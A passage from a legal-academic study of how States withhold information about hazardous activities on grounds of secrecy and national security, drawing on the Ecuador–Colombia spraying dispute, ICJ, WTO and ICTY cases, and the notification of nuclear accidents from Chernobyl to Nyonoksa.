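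On 3 April 2009 Ecuador's lawyers asked the US State Department for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government documents. Seven months later the department sent maps and a disk of data for 2000 to 2008. The disk held 247,977 spray lines within 20 kilometres of Ecuador, of which 114,525 were within 10 kilometres. A spray line is the track of an aircraft while releasing herbicide. One flight must have produced many spray lines, because those within 10 kilometres average about 11 litres each, though Ecuador often called the lines "flights".

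Colombia had assured the Court that its pilots strictly observed the limits meant to prevent drift. Ecuador compared the lines within 10 kilometres with those limits and counted at least the following breaches:

| Limit | Spray lines in breach | Share of the 114,525 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of 165 miles per hour | 75,841 | 66% |
| Release height of 50 metres | 16,143 | 14% |
| Dose of 23.65 litres per hectare | 27,429 | 24% |
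| Spraying by day only | 24,540 | 21% |

These figures are Ecuador's, and some are more certain than others. The equipment recorded altitude above sea level, for example, so calculating the height above the crops required an estimate of ground elevation. Exceeding a limit also makes drift more likely but does not prove that any spray reached Ecuador. Still, the figures were specific enough that Colombia had to answer them. Ecuador also asked the Court to draw inferences from Colombia's failure to produce its own records, citing the Court's observation in a 2010 judgment that a public authority can generally document its compliance with the law.

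Colombia (2012) contested the alleged breaches in its last pleading. It had obtained the same records from Washington and argued that they undermined Ecuador's witnesses, many of whom described spraying at times when the data showed none. It accused Ecuador of using the documents selectively. It also argued that the prevailing wind blew away from Ecuador, not towards it as Ecuador had assumed, and that any spray that did cross the border was insignificant. The two governments were by then arguing about the same data, which they could have done years earlier if Colombia had handed over the records.

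Ecuador was lucky that it could get data from the United States, which sponsored the spraying. Few hazardous activities have a foreign sponsor that keeps detailed records and must consider releasing them to anyone who asks. But the data arrived more than two years after spraying near the border had stopped in early 2007, too late for anybody to keep children indoors or take samples. The United States disclosed the name Roundup Export and the path of each aircraft but, like Colombia, did not disclose every ingredient. The Environmental Protection Agency's reports left out those that might be commercially confidential.

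### The 2013 settlement

The foreign ministers signed a settlement in September 2013. Ecuador's American law firm, Foley Hoag, announced the main terms in a press release, *Ecuador Wins Favorable Settlement from Colombia, Terminates Aerial Spraying Case* (Business Wire). Colombia agreed not to spray within 10 kilometres of the border. Outside that zone, it accepted limits on the spray's composition, the dose per hectare, and the height and speed of flights, and agreed not to spray when wind or temperature exceeded set levels. It also agreed to pay compensation, which newspapers reported as 15 million dollars, though the press release gives no figure.

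The firm did not mention any duty to share information. But according to the Court's order of 13 September 2013, which removed the case from its list, the agreement provides for continuing exchanges of information about the spraying, a joint commission to check for drift, and a procedure for settling disputes.

The settlement's most useful term is probably the one that lets Colombia gradually spray closer to the border if it keeps to the operating limits and no herbicide drifts into Ecuador. Before the settlement, Ecuador had to prove harm with facts that Colombia held. Under the agreement, Colombia has a reason to produce those facts, because without them it cannot easily show that it has met the conditions for a narrower exclusion zone.

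Because the case was settled, no court decided whether Colombia owed Ecuador the full list of ingredients, or whether a manufacturer's secret could have justified leaving some out. The Stockholm Convention's override of confidentiality for health and safety information would not have settled the matter, since the treaty does not regulate glyphosate. There was also little time to test the settlement's provisions on information, because Colombia suspended aerial spraying of coca throughout the country in 2015, after the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic.

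## How courts review a State's claim of national security

If Ecuador's case had gone to judgment and Colombia had said the missing study was classified, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) would have had to decide whether to take Colombia's word for it. A government usually holds the only good evidence about its own secrets. Judges cannot easily tell whether disclosing a document would do harm if they never see it, and a government that fears disclosure will be reluctant to show it to them.

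International courts have faced national security claims in disputes about mines, genocide, a murder investigation and trade, though apparently not yet under a treaty on hazardous activities. They have been fairly willing to ask whether a claim is honest and plausible, but they have seldom obtained the document the State withheld.

### Corfu Channel and the naval orders

The Corfu Channel case, an early source of the duty to warn, involved secrets on both sides. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and by Britain's count 44 men died. Albania denied knowing the mines were there. Britain later refused to show its naval orders to the Court.

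In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), Britain could not prove to the ICJ who had laid the mines. It accused Yugoslavia of laying them with Albania's connivance, but the Court required more certainty for so grave a charge. Albania's responsibility therefore depended on whether it knew of the minefield. The Court refused to presume that knowledge merely because Albania controlled the waters, and it left the burden of proof on Britain. However, it accepted that a State with exclusive control of its territory also controls the evidence, so the victim should be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided those inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

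Some of the evidence came from Albania's own conduct. It had watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers in May 1946. Yet even when it knew of the minefield, it did not protest the mining of its waters or open an inquiry. The rest was geographical. The nearest mine lay only 500 metres from the shore, and the minelayers would have needed at least two hours. In Albania, naval experts appointed by the Court tested a blacked-out motor vessel on a moonless night, and observers at a monastery used as a look-out post both saw and heard it. The Court concluded that Albania must have known of the minelaying. Albanian look-outs had reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, so there was enough time to warn them.

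The ICJ also said that a State cannot answer questions about an unlawful act on its territory just by saying it does not know what happened. The State may have to explain, up to a point, what it did to find out. This helps an affected State that suspects an accident across the border and receives only a denial.

Five of the sixteen judges voted against holding Albania responsible. One of them, Milovan Zoričić, objected that nobody knew the date of the minelaying or the weather that night, and that the look-outs might have seen ships pass without realising that the ships were laying mines. These doubts are reasonable, but if the Court had insisted on direct proof, Albania would have benefited from being the only State able to supply it.

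Albania counterclaimed that the British ships had violated its sovereignty, partly by spying on its coastal defences. The commander of one destroyer had reported studying the defences "with reference to XCU", a code for certain naval orders. When the Court asked for the orders, the British agent pleaded naval secrecy, and British witnesses refused to answer questions about them.

A court in this position can draw an adverse inference, concluding that the withheld evidence would have hurt the party withholding it. The Court declined to do so, saying that it could not draw from the refusal any conclusions "differing from those to which the actual events gave rise". It noted the British agent's statement that the orders dealt only with what to do if guns on the coast opened fire, and it held that the October passage was lawful.

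The Court arguably treated Britain more leniently than Albania. Britain controlled its orders as completely as Albania controlled its coast, and the Court could not check the British agent's account of them. But the Court had a good deal of independent evidence of what the Albanian look-outs must have seen, and little evidence that XCU contained orders for a spying mission beyond an ambiguous sentence and Britain's refusal to produce the document. A neighbour's secrecy can therefore help an affected State's case when some evidence already supports it, but will probably not make up for a lack of evidence.

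### The redacted minutes in the Bosnian Genocide case

The Court was even more cautious when Bosnia sued Serbia over genocide during the war of 1992 to 1995. Bosnia wanted the minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, which directed the Yugoslav army, because it hoped they would show how far Belgrade controlled the Bosnian Serb forces that killed more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. Serbia had given the minutes to the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), but the public copies had passages blacked out.

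In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), Bosnia twice asked the ICJ to obtain unedited copies of redacted Serbian documents. Serbia answered that the redacted passages were military secrets and that national security required it to withhold them. The Court refused both requests, observing that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the records of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It noted Bosnia's suggestion that the Court could draw its own conclusions from the redactions, but did not say whether it had drawn any. It found that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish the genocide at Srebrenica, but had neither committed it nor been complicit in it.

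The Court's vice-president, Awn Shawkat Al-Khasawneh, criticised this in a dissent quoted in *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?*, an article by the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR). He regretted that the Court had not acted although Bosnia had alerted it to the redactions. He thought the Court should at least have let Bosnia rely on inference more freely, as it had let Britain do in 1949. Some observers blamed Bosnia's lawyers for not pressing harder, but Sakib Softić, one of the lawyers, told IWPR that they had asked for an order and that the Court had said it had enough evidence.

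The criticism is persuasive, because Bosnia lost its main claims for lack of proof of Serbia's intent and control, and it is hard to see how the Court could have had enough evidence without the minutes. Whether the hidden passages would have changed the result is unknown, since the judges had not read them. The Court could not have forced Serbia to produce them, because Article 49 of its Statute only lets it call for documents and take formal note of a refusal. Still, a request would have taken little effort, and refusing it would have put Serbia in a more awkward position than not being asked.

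There was also reason to doubt Serbia's motives. According to a press report reproduced on memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa*, officials from Belgrade told the ICTY that they wanted the minutes edited to avoid harming Serbia's case at the ICJ, even while they pleaded national security. If the report is right, the security claim was at least partly a litigation tactic. Losing a lawsuit does not normally threaten a State's security, though it can be expensive and humiliating. A State might be similarly tempted to claim national security over a report on an accident at a hazardous plant, because the report may contain both military details and proof of negligence.

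### Clauses that let the State decide

Neither Britain nor Serbia was relying on a treaty exception. Where a treaty has one, a court must first establish whose judgement counts under its wording. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, has a security exception in article XXI. Under paragraph (a), nothing in the treaty requires a State to supply "any information the disclosure of which it considers contrary to its essential security interests".

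The words "it considers" make a clause like article XXI(a) self-judging. A court then decides whether the State genuinely believes that disclosure would harm its security, rather than whether it would. Article 14 of the 2001 prevention articles, which protects "vital" information, has no such words. If State A withheld the tonnage of its rocket propellant under article 14, it would have to show that the figure was vital. Under a clause like article XXI(a), it would have to show only that it honestly regarded disclosure as contrary to its essential security interests.

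The ICJ relied on this distinction in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The security clause in the two States' trade treaty lacked the words "it considers", which appear in article XXI, and the Court cited this difference to explain why it could judge for itself whether the American measures were necessary. It reviewed a similar clause in a 2003 case between Iran and the United States. *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), a World Trade Organization panel report, describes both rulings but treats them as limited to the treaties concerned. The rulings still support the view that a court could fully review a claim under article 14.

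Article 302 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is a useful comparison because it binds most States and deals specifically with information. It lets a State withhold information whose disclosure "is contrary to" its essential security interests, again without the words "it considers". It also expressly preserves the right to use the Convention's procedures for settling disputes.

| Clause | Test for withholding information | Whose judgement the wording makes decisive |
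|---|---|---|
| GATT, article XXI(a) | Disclosure is contrary to essential security interests | The State's, because "it considers" |
| Law of the Sea Convention, article 302 | Disclosure is contrary to essential security interests | A court's, if it has jurisdiction |
| Prevention articles, article 14 | Information is vital to national security | A court's, if it has jurisdiction |

Courts do not always defer much to a State, even when a clause contains the words "it considers". The European Union's founding treaties contain an information clause almost identical to article XXI(a). Finland and several other member States relied on it to justify importing military equipment without paying customs duties, arguing that the necessary paperwork would reveal military secrets to the Union. In 2009 the EU Court of Justice rejected the argument because the States had not proved that they needed the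 exception, and because the officials who would handle the papers were bound by confidentiality. That court has unusually strong powers over its member States, so its approach may not suit other courts. But its reasoning about confidentiality would apply equally to a safety file shared in confidence with a neighbouring State.

### Good faith and the duty to give reasons

The ICJ considered a self-judging exception to a duty to share information in a case Djibouti brought against France. Bernard Borrel, a French judge working in Djibouti, had died there in 1995, and both countries investigated. In November 2004 Djibouti formally requested the 35-volume French file. A 1986 treaty required the two States to help each other in criminal cases, but article 2(c) let either refuse if it considered that helping was likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests.

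A French investigating judge refused the request in February 2005. She explained in an internal document that the file contained declassified intelligence papers and that handing it over would endanger French agents. In June the French ambassador wrote that France was "not in a position to comply", without saying why. France told the Court that it had sent a letter citing article 2(c) the week before the ambassador wrote, but it could not prove that the letter had been sent. Djibouti learned the judge's reasons only in July 2007, from France's written defence.

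In *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters (Djibouti v. France)* (2008), the ICJ accepted that article 2 of the treaty gave France "a very considerable discretion" but held that France had to exercise it in good faith. France therefore had to show that its reasons were among those the treaty allowed and that the proper authority had taken the decision. The Court was satisfied on both points.

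The ICJ reviewed France's claim lightly, reading the investigating judge's explanation but not the intelligence papers. Djibouti had suggested removing or blacking out the sensitive parts, and the Court admitted that the explanation did not make clear why this was impossible. France's lawyers said that some 25 intelligence notes had permeated the whole file, and the Court did not check this. *Declaration of Judge Keith* points out how limited the Court's examination of the reasons was. France would have had a harder time under article 14, which would have required it to give Djibouti as much of the file as possible and to explain why it could release none.

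France lost on a separate point because article 17 of the 1986 treaty required reasons for any refusal and the ambassador's letter contained none. The Court held that the breach remained even though Djibouti learned the reasons during the lawsuit. It also held that even the missing letter would have been inadequate, because it merely cited article 2(c). France owed "some brief further explanation", which helps the refusing State show its good faith and may let the other State change its request to avoid the problem.

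The Court's only remedy was a declaration that France had breached article 17, which it held was sufficient satisfaction. France could still rely on the exception despite failing to give reasons, so it did not have to hand over the file. France's duty to give reasons came from an express provision, and neither article 14 nor the Espoo Convention's secrecy clause contains one. An affected State would therefore have to derive the duty from good faith. The 2008 judgment offers some support for doing so but is not a direct precedent.

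### What the World Trade Organization panel could review

The WTO panel examined in more detail how a self-judging clause works. From 2014 Russia restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. Ukraine complained in 2016. Russia relied on article XXI(b)(iii), which allows action that a State "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the State takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Russia argued that the panel could only record that Russia had invoked the clause.

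The WTO panel disagreed and divided the clause into parts. It held that it could decide whether there was a war or other emergency, and whether Russia had acted during it, because these were objective facts. Article XXI(b) lists the circumstances in which a State may act, including those involving nuclear materials and arms traffic, and the panel reasoned that the list would be pointless if each State could decide whether those circumstances existed. The panel also held that political or economic disputes alone did not count as an emergency.

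The panel generally left Russia to define its own essential security interests, but good faith prevented Russia from relabelling ordinary trade interests as security. Russia could also judge whether its restrictions were necessary. The panel asked only whether they met "a minimum requirement of plausibility" as measures protecting those interests (quoted in *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, 2019). The further an emergency was from armed conflict, the more precisely a State would have to explain its interests. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had plainly deteriorated into an emergency and the restrictions were not implausible as a response.

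Russia at first refused to describe the emergency in any detail, arguing that article XXI(a) meant nobody could require it to explain further. It then offered the panel a "hypothetical" involving unrest in a neighbouring country, lost control of a border, refugees and sanctions. When the panel asked how closely this matched reality, Russia's representative said that it had used a hypothetical to avoid introducing information it could not disclose, and pointed to a report in which Ukraine had mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the conflict in the east. The panel accepted this as enough to identify the emergency, which was already public knowledge. A secret laboratory would be a much harder case, because the State could not point to public facts to make its claim plausible.

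The panel did not interpret article XXI(a), although Russia invoked it. Paragraph (b) lists the circumstances in which it applies, and that list gave the panel its strongest basis for review. Paragraph (a) has no such list, so a State can invoke it in peacetime and for any kind of information. The requirements of good faith and plausibility would presumably still apply, but they may be the only limits. A neighbour would therefore find it harder to challenge a refusal to share information under a treaty on dangerous activities that copied article XXI(a) than under one that copied article 14.

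### The argument that only the State can judge

The United States, a third party in the Russian case, opposed any review. It accepted that the panel formally had jurisdiction but called the dispute "non-justiciable", meaning unsuitable for legal judgment, because it saw no legal criteria for assessing what a State considers essential to its security. It said every WTO member has an inherent right to decide such matters.

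This position has some force. Governments have intelligence that judges lack, and they answer to their own citizens if they misjudge a threat. A State with a genuine claim may still lose if it can defend a secret only by revealing part of it. States might also refuse to join a treaty that let foreign judges overrule them on security. These arguments are more convincing for information than for trade restrictions, because a State can withdraw a tariff after losing a case but cannot make disclosed information secret again.

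The WTO panel's main answer was that a State's obligations would depend on its own will if invoking the exception settled the matter. The drafting history also weakened the American argument. According to archival research by Kenneth Vandevelde that the panel cited, the American delegation debated the issue in 1947. Some members wanted each State to have an independent power to interpret the exception, but others feared that foreign governments would abuse it. Those who feared abuse won a vote within the delegation. The American delegate then told Australia that a State harmed by a security measure could still seek "redress of some kind" even if the measure did not violate the treaty. The same idea could apply to secrecy, with a State keeping its secret but compensating a neighbour for the cost of preparing without the information.

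The ruling did not change American policy. According to the Canadian Bar Association's *WTO panel* (2019), it in effect rejected a defence that the United States was using in six disputes about its steel and aluminium tariffs. In December 2022 other panels rejected that defence, finding that the tariffs did not respond to an emergency in international relations. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because Washington had blocked appointments, so the rulings never took effect. When China complained about new American tariffs in 2025, the United States again replied that WTO dispute settlement could not review issues of national security.

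### Closed hearings at the Yugoslavia tribunal

The ICTY made the boldest claim to see secret documents. In 1997, while the tribunal was preparing to try Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, a trial chamber subpoenaed military papers from Croatia and its defence minister. Croatia appealed and, according to IWPR, argued that only the UN Security Council could examine whether Croatia's security concerns were legitimate.

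The appeals chamber unanimously quashed the subpoenas, because a court cannot threaten a State with penalties as it can a private witness, but it held that the tribunal could issue binding orders to States. In the ICTY's *Judgement on the Request of the Republic of Croatia for Review* (1997), the chamber also rejected a general right to withhold evidence on security grounds, since such a right could make trials impossible. To account for legitimate concerns, the tribunal would test States' security claims in hearings closed to the public and the other side.

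The procedure was designed to let a State prove its claim without spreading the secret:

- The State could submit the documents to a single judge, which the majority preferred to a full chamber of three because fewer people would see them.
- The judge would hear the State in private, and nobody would make a transcript.
- The judge would return documents that were irrelevant, or whose relevance did not justify the risk to security, without filing them in the tribunal's registry.
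- The State could black out parts of the remaining documents if a senior official explained why in a sworn statement.

In exceptional cases, the State could withhold a highly sensitive document of little relevance. To do so, the responsible minister had to swear to having personally examined the document, describe it briefly, and explain why it mattered little to the trial and why it had to stay secret. The judge could ask for more detail or order a hearing.

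This procedure would suit a dispute about a hazardous plant quite well. One judge, perhaps with a security-cleared engineer, could read the classified assessment and tell the affected State only how far an explosion might reach. However, the affected State could not challenge what the judge was told. In the MOX plant arbitration, Ireland's independent lawyers could read the commercial secrets, although its nuclear expert could not. A State of origin would probably refuse to show military secrets even to independent lawyers.

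The ICTY also had authority that most courts lack, because the Security Council had created it under its powers to maintain peace and every UN member had to cooperate with it. But it had no police, and its only real sanction was to report a disobedient State to the Council. Croatia kept many of its archives closed until a new government took office in 2000. The tribunal sentenced Blaškić to 45 years that March, then reduced the sentence to nine years in 2004 after an appeal that drew on newly available evidence. *International Criminal Tribunals and State Sources of Proof* (2004) contrasts the tribunal's power of review with the International Criminal Court's treaty, which governments negotiated themselves and which gives States more protection.

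### Finding a court in time

An affected State must also find a court with jurisdiction. Britain and Albania agreed to submit the Corfu Channel case to the ICJ, and France consented to Djibouti's case after Djibouti had filed it. Fewer than half of the UN's members accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance for disputes in general. The United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s, and neither China nor Russia accepts it. The Law of the Sea Convention has compulsory procedures for settling disputes but lets States exclude disputes about military activities, as Britain, China, France and Russia have done. A government can therefore accept a narrow secrecy exception and still prevent any court from applying it to its armed forces.

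Litigation is also slow. Djibouti first asked for the Borrel file in June 2004 and waited three years to learn why it had been refused. Ukraine waited more than two and a half years for the panel's report. An interim order can come much faster. The law of the sea tribunal ordered an exchange of information about the MOX plant within a month of Ireland's request. But people living near a dangerous installation may need the information before a court could hold a hearing, which is one reason some treaties rely on inspectors.

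## Radioactive releases and military secrecy

States downwind of a nuclear accident depend on a prompt warning from the State of origin or, failing that, on their own instruments.

### Chernobyl and the alarm in Sweden

Reactor No. 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at about half past one in the morning on 26 April 1986. The energy ministry informed the leadership in Moscow the same day, in a memorandum translated as the National Security Archive's *Urgent Report* (1986), that the roof and parts of the walls had collapsed and that the fire was out by 3.30. It was badly wrong about the fire, as the reactor's graphite burned for days, so the leaders may not have grasped the scale of the release at first. But the authorities clearly knew it was dangerous by 27 April, when they evacuated Pripyat, the town beside the plant, and they still did not warn other countries.

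Sweden found out by chance on 28 April, when radioactive dust turned up on a worker's shoes at its Forsmark nuclear plant. The staff assumed that one of their three reactors was leaking. They alerted the public authorities at 12.15 and closed the plant to non-essential traffic 15 minutes later, according to the Laka Foundation. Meanwhile, a Swedish meteorologist used wind data to trace the dust to the south-western Soviet Union. The Kyiv Post reports that Sweden's embassy in Moscow raised this with Soviet officials, who denied it, and that a second inquiry that afternoon also brought no confirmation.

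That evening the official news agency Tass issued a 44-word statement, according to Bowdoin College's *Chernobyl in the News April-May 1986*. Tass acknowledged an accident and a damaged reactor but gave neither the date of the explosion nor any radiation figures. A working record translated by the National Security Archive shows that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had agreed that day to prepare a press announcement. It is unclear whether it would have done so without the Swedish inquiries. A day later the Soviet Union asked Sweden for help putting out the fire, according to UPI's *Soviets ask Swedish help in extinguishing reactor fire* (1986). The Soviet Union's silence had delayed its neighbours' precautions and its own access to foreign expertise.

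Moscow stayed silent about the accident and, for a few hours, denied it. It did not plead national security or argue that the accident fell outside its duties. No general treaty on nuclear accidents existed at the time, but the customary duty to warn, which the International Court of Justice had recognised in the Corfu Channel case, arguably already applied.

### What the Early Notification Convention requires

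States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it entered into force on 27 October 1986. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists 136 parties, including four international organisations. Russia has been bound by the convention since January 1987.

The text, in the United Nations' *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986), applies only to an accident that meets two conditions. The accident must have caused, or be capable of causing, a release across a border that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". It must also involve something on the list in article 1:

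- "any nuclear reactor wherever located"
- any nuclear fuel cycle facility or radioactive waste facility
- the transport and storage of nuclear fuel or radioactive waste
- radioisotopes (radioactive forms of an element) for agricultural, industrial, medical and related scientific purposes
- radioisotopes that generate power in space objects

The entry on reactors makes no exception for military ones, so on its ordinary meaning it covers a nuclear submarine's reactor. Nuclear weapons are not on the list. The entry on radioisotopes covers only civilian purposes, a limit that became important in 2019.

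When an accident meets both conditions, article 2 requires the State to notify the States that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) "forthwith". It must then promptly send them the information specified in article 5. This includes the time, place and nature of the accident, the facility involved, the assumed or established cause, the quantity and composition of the release, the weather, monitoring results and any protective measures outside the site. The State must send updates as the emergency develops.

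The Convention has no secrecy exception, so no clause allows a State to leave out the composition of a release because it would reveal an industrial process or a military design. A State can instead rely on the Convention's qualified wording, which requires only data "then available", the exact location "where appropriate", and a description of the release "as far as is practicable and appropriate". The argument that "appropriate" covers security concerns is weak when neighbouring States need the information to protect people, because the treaty's purpose is to limit harm abroad.

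Under article 5(3), recipients may use the information without restriction unless the State of origin provided it in confidence. The State must therefore disclose the information but can limit what others do with it, much as under article 22 of the Industrial Accidents Convention. This protection is fairly weak, because article 4 requires the IAEA to pass the information to any party or member State that asks and does not expressly exclude confidential material. A State worried about a particular rival would have reason to hesitate before disclosing information.

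### Why accidents with nuclear weapons stayed voluntary

Article 3 of the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident provides that States "may notify" accidents other than those in article 1, which leaves weapons accidents to the discretion of the State that has the weapons. This is probably because mandatory notice would have revealed where the weapons were. A duty to report the exact location of an accident would have been hard to reconcile, for instance, with the United States and British policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons at particular places. Because the drafters left weapons off the list in article 1, they did not have to write a security exception and argue over its wording.

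The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1997), which collects States' declarations, records that India complained that the treaty discriminated between nuclear-weapon States and others. Mauritius and Saudi Arabia pointed out that fallout from a weapon would be just as harmful as fallout from a power station.

All five recognised nuclear-weapon States (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) declared in 1986 that they would notify such accidents anyway. Britain said it "would in practice" notify the IAEA and affected States of an accident to military facilities or equipment with consequences of the kind described in article 1. In a note of November 1986, the Resident Representative of China to the IAEA (1986) promised notice "on a voluntary basis" of other accidents that might have radiological effects across a border.

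It is uncertain whether these promises are legally binding. India ratified the Convention in reliance on them, and announced that it considered public declarations of policy as valid as other international commitments. The International Court of Justice had given this view some support in 1974, when it held that public statements by French leaders bound France to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the Court required an intention to be bound, and a State that promises to act "on a voluntary basis" seems to deny having one. An affected State would also struggle to find a court with jurisdiction. By the end of 1996, all of the five except Britain had opted out of the Convention's binding procedures for settling disputes.

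### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan reported ruthenium-106 in the air. This radioactive fission product has a half-life of about a year and is not normally present in the atmosphere. The laboratory alerted the Ring of Five, an informal network that scientists from five countries founded in the mid-1980s. The network now has members in 22 countries. Czech, Austrian and Norwegian laboratories reported the same substance later that day.

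*Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, by Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, is the fullest account. It draws on more than 1,100 measurements of air and about 200 of fallout from some 330 sampling locations. It estimates that the source released 250 terabecquerels at once (a terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second), nearly 500 times the ruthenium-106 released by an explosion at the Siberian reprocessing plant Tomsk-7 in 1993. The wind patterns and timing pointed to the southern Urals in Russia, and possibly to Mayak, a large nuclear complex there that reprocesses spent fuel.

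The cloud was harmless by the time it reached other countries. The highest reading in Europe, at Zimnicea in Romania, was 176 millibecquerels per cubic metre. Based on conversion figures from France's radiation protection institute, IRSN (2023), an adult breathing that air for three days would receive less than a thousandth of the recommended annual dose limit for the public.

On 7 October the IAEA asked 43 States for their measurements and for any known source, and none reported an accident. Russia referred the agency to a statement by Rosatom, its State nuclear corporation, that no incidents had occurred at the corporation's sites. In November Russia's weather service disclosed that it had measured ruthenium in the southern Urals in late September, but Mayak immediately denied being the source. In December Russian officials argued that the soil around Mayak showed no traces of ruthenium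 and suggested that a satellite's nuclear battery had burned up in the atmosphere.

Masson and colleagues had good grounds for rejecting the satellite theory. Mountain stations measured less ruthenium than stations lower down, whereas a satellite breaking up overhead should have produced the opposite pattern, and no space organisation was missing a satellite. Some filters also held traces of ruthenium-103, which has a half-life of only 39 days and would have largely decayed in an old battery. The argument about the soil is harder to dismiss. A French group took eight samples at least 16 kilometres from Mayak and found a raised level in only one. One might expect more after so large a release, though eight samples could easily miss a narrow plume.

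A Russian institute set up an international commission on the 2017 ruthenium-106 release, which met twice in early 2018 and reached no joint conclusion on the source. The European regulators' group asked about taking measurements on site but did not get a positive answer, according to ENSREG's *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*. Its members' simulations placed the release between the Volga and the Urals but could not identify the exact location.

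Isotope evidence points away from military secrecy as the explanation for the denials, although Mayak once made plutonium for Soviet bombs. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) compared the stable ruthenium in a Vienna air filter from the days of the cloud with that in four filters from other dates. Fuel used to make weapons plutonium spends little time in a reactor, so its mixture of isotopes differs from that of fuel that has generated electricity for years. The ruthenium in the filter matched spent civilian fuel from a Russian type of power reactor. One theory is that Mayak was processing unusually fresh fuel to make a radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy.

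If that is right, the list in article 1 did not excuse Russia, because a reprocessing plant is a fuel cycle facility. Russia's better defence would have been that so small a dose abroad had no "radiological safety significance". Even that is doubtful, since the test includes accidents that "may" have significant effects, and an operator that has just released 250 terabecquerels cannot be sure where the wind will carry them. Russia did not argue the point, because it maintained that there had been no accident. The operator may also have concealed the release from the government, which would then have had no "available" information to report. Russia would still have to explain why its regulator did not find out.

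### The explosion at Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval missile range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed several specialists. Two days later Rosatom announced that five of its employees had died in an accident involving "isotopic power sources", according to Webb's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (2019). Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) gives a total of seven deaths.

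Russia also hosted seven detectors that sent readings to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, which monitors the world for secret nuclear tests. They began to go silent two days after the explosion, and by 13 August only two were still transmitting. Russian officials at first blamed "communication and network issues". On 20 August Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that sending the data was "strictly voluntary" and that the organisation's mandate did not cover the development of weapons.

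Five stations are unlikely to have broken down by chance within days. The CTBTO's head published a simulation in which the plume reached the Zalesovo station, in Siberia, on 13 August, and The Moscow Times (2019) reported that Zalesovo stopped transmitting that same day. But Bilibino, in the far east, also stopped transmitting that day, although it lay outside the simulated plume. Bilibino and another station, Peleduy, later resumed and began sending the missing data, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019). Ryabkov still had a legal point, because the test-ban treaty had not entered into force.

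When the IAEA asked about the accident, Russia replied that the Early Notification Convention did not apply because the site was not a facility "for the peaceful use of nuclear energy". It added that radiation in the region was at its natural level. Russia was arguing that the accident fell outside the Convention's scope. It did not claim an exception to the duty to notify, and the Convention contains no such exception.

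The claim about peaceful use does not fit the text, because Article 1 has no general requirement that a facility be peaceful. Whether the article applied depends on what exploded. Its list would include a small reactor, but it covers radioisotopes only for civilian purposes and in space objects, which would exclude a radioisotope battery for a weapon. American analysts at the Middlebury Institute concluded from satellite images and ship movements that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and a Kremlin spokesman appeared to confirm this on 21 August. A scientist at the University of Vienna (2019) noted fission isotopes that indicated a reactor accident. If they were right, Russia's stated reason was wrong, and it had to rely on there being no significant danger abroad. That may well have been true, since the known rise in radiation was local and brief, but other States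 had to take Russia's word for it.

Whether the Convention applied depended on the design of the device, which Russia wanted to hide. A scope limit of this kind can therefore be harder to check than a secrecy exception. The Soviet Union's 1986 pledge to report military accidents did not help, because it covered only accidents that might have radiological consequences across a border.

If the International Law Commission's prevention articles had been binding, they would have given Russia fewer grounds for not notifying other States. They have no general exemption for military activities, and article 14 does not state that its secrecy exception covers emergency notification. Article 17 also applies to an emergency concerning any activity that carries a risk of significant harm abroad, whatever the size of the particular release. A reprocessing plant on the scale of Mayak would probably carry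 such a risk. A missile test on a remote coast might not, although flying a reactor around the Arctic plainly poses more than a local risk.

### Whether detection from abroad makes secrecy pointless

Each government tried to say little about these events, but foreigners found out within days. An optimist could conclude that radioactive releases cannot be kept secret for long, and that the number of air filters available to detect them matters more than the precise wording of the treaties.

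A government that expects other States to detect a radioactive release has a reason to disclose it early, if only to avoid looking dishonest as well as careless. After Chernobyl, Soviet denials lasted less than a day once Sweden had the wind data. Other States detected the 2017 ruthenium release even though the dose was too small to harm anyone. At Nyonoksa, the attempt at secrecy seems to have drawn more attention to the missile than a plain announcement would have.

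The instruments detected that radioactive material had escaped and roughly where it came from, but they did not establish the cause. It took until 2020 to show that the ruthenium probably came from civilian fuel, and the account of what went wrong at Mayak, if anything did, is still an inference. No State has accepted responsibility. Article 5 of the Convention requires a State to report the cause and likely course of an accident because neighbouring States need both to judge whether more radioactive material is coming. On 28 April 1986, Swedish officials could measure the dust, but they could not tell whether the reactor was still burning or whether a second one was in danger.

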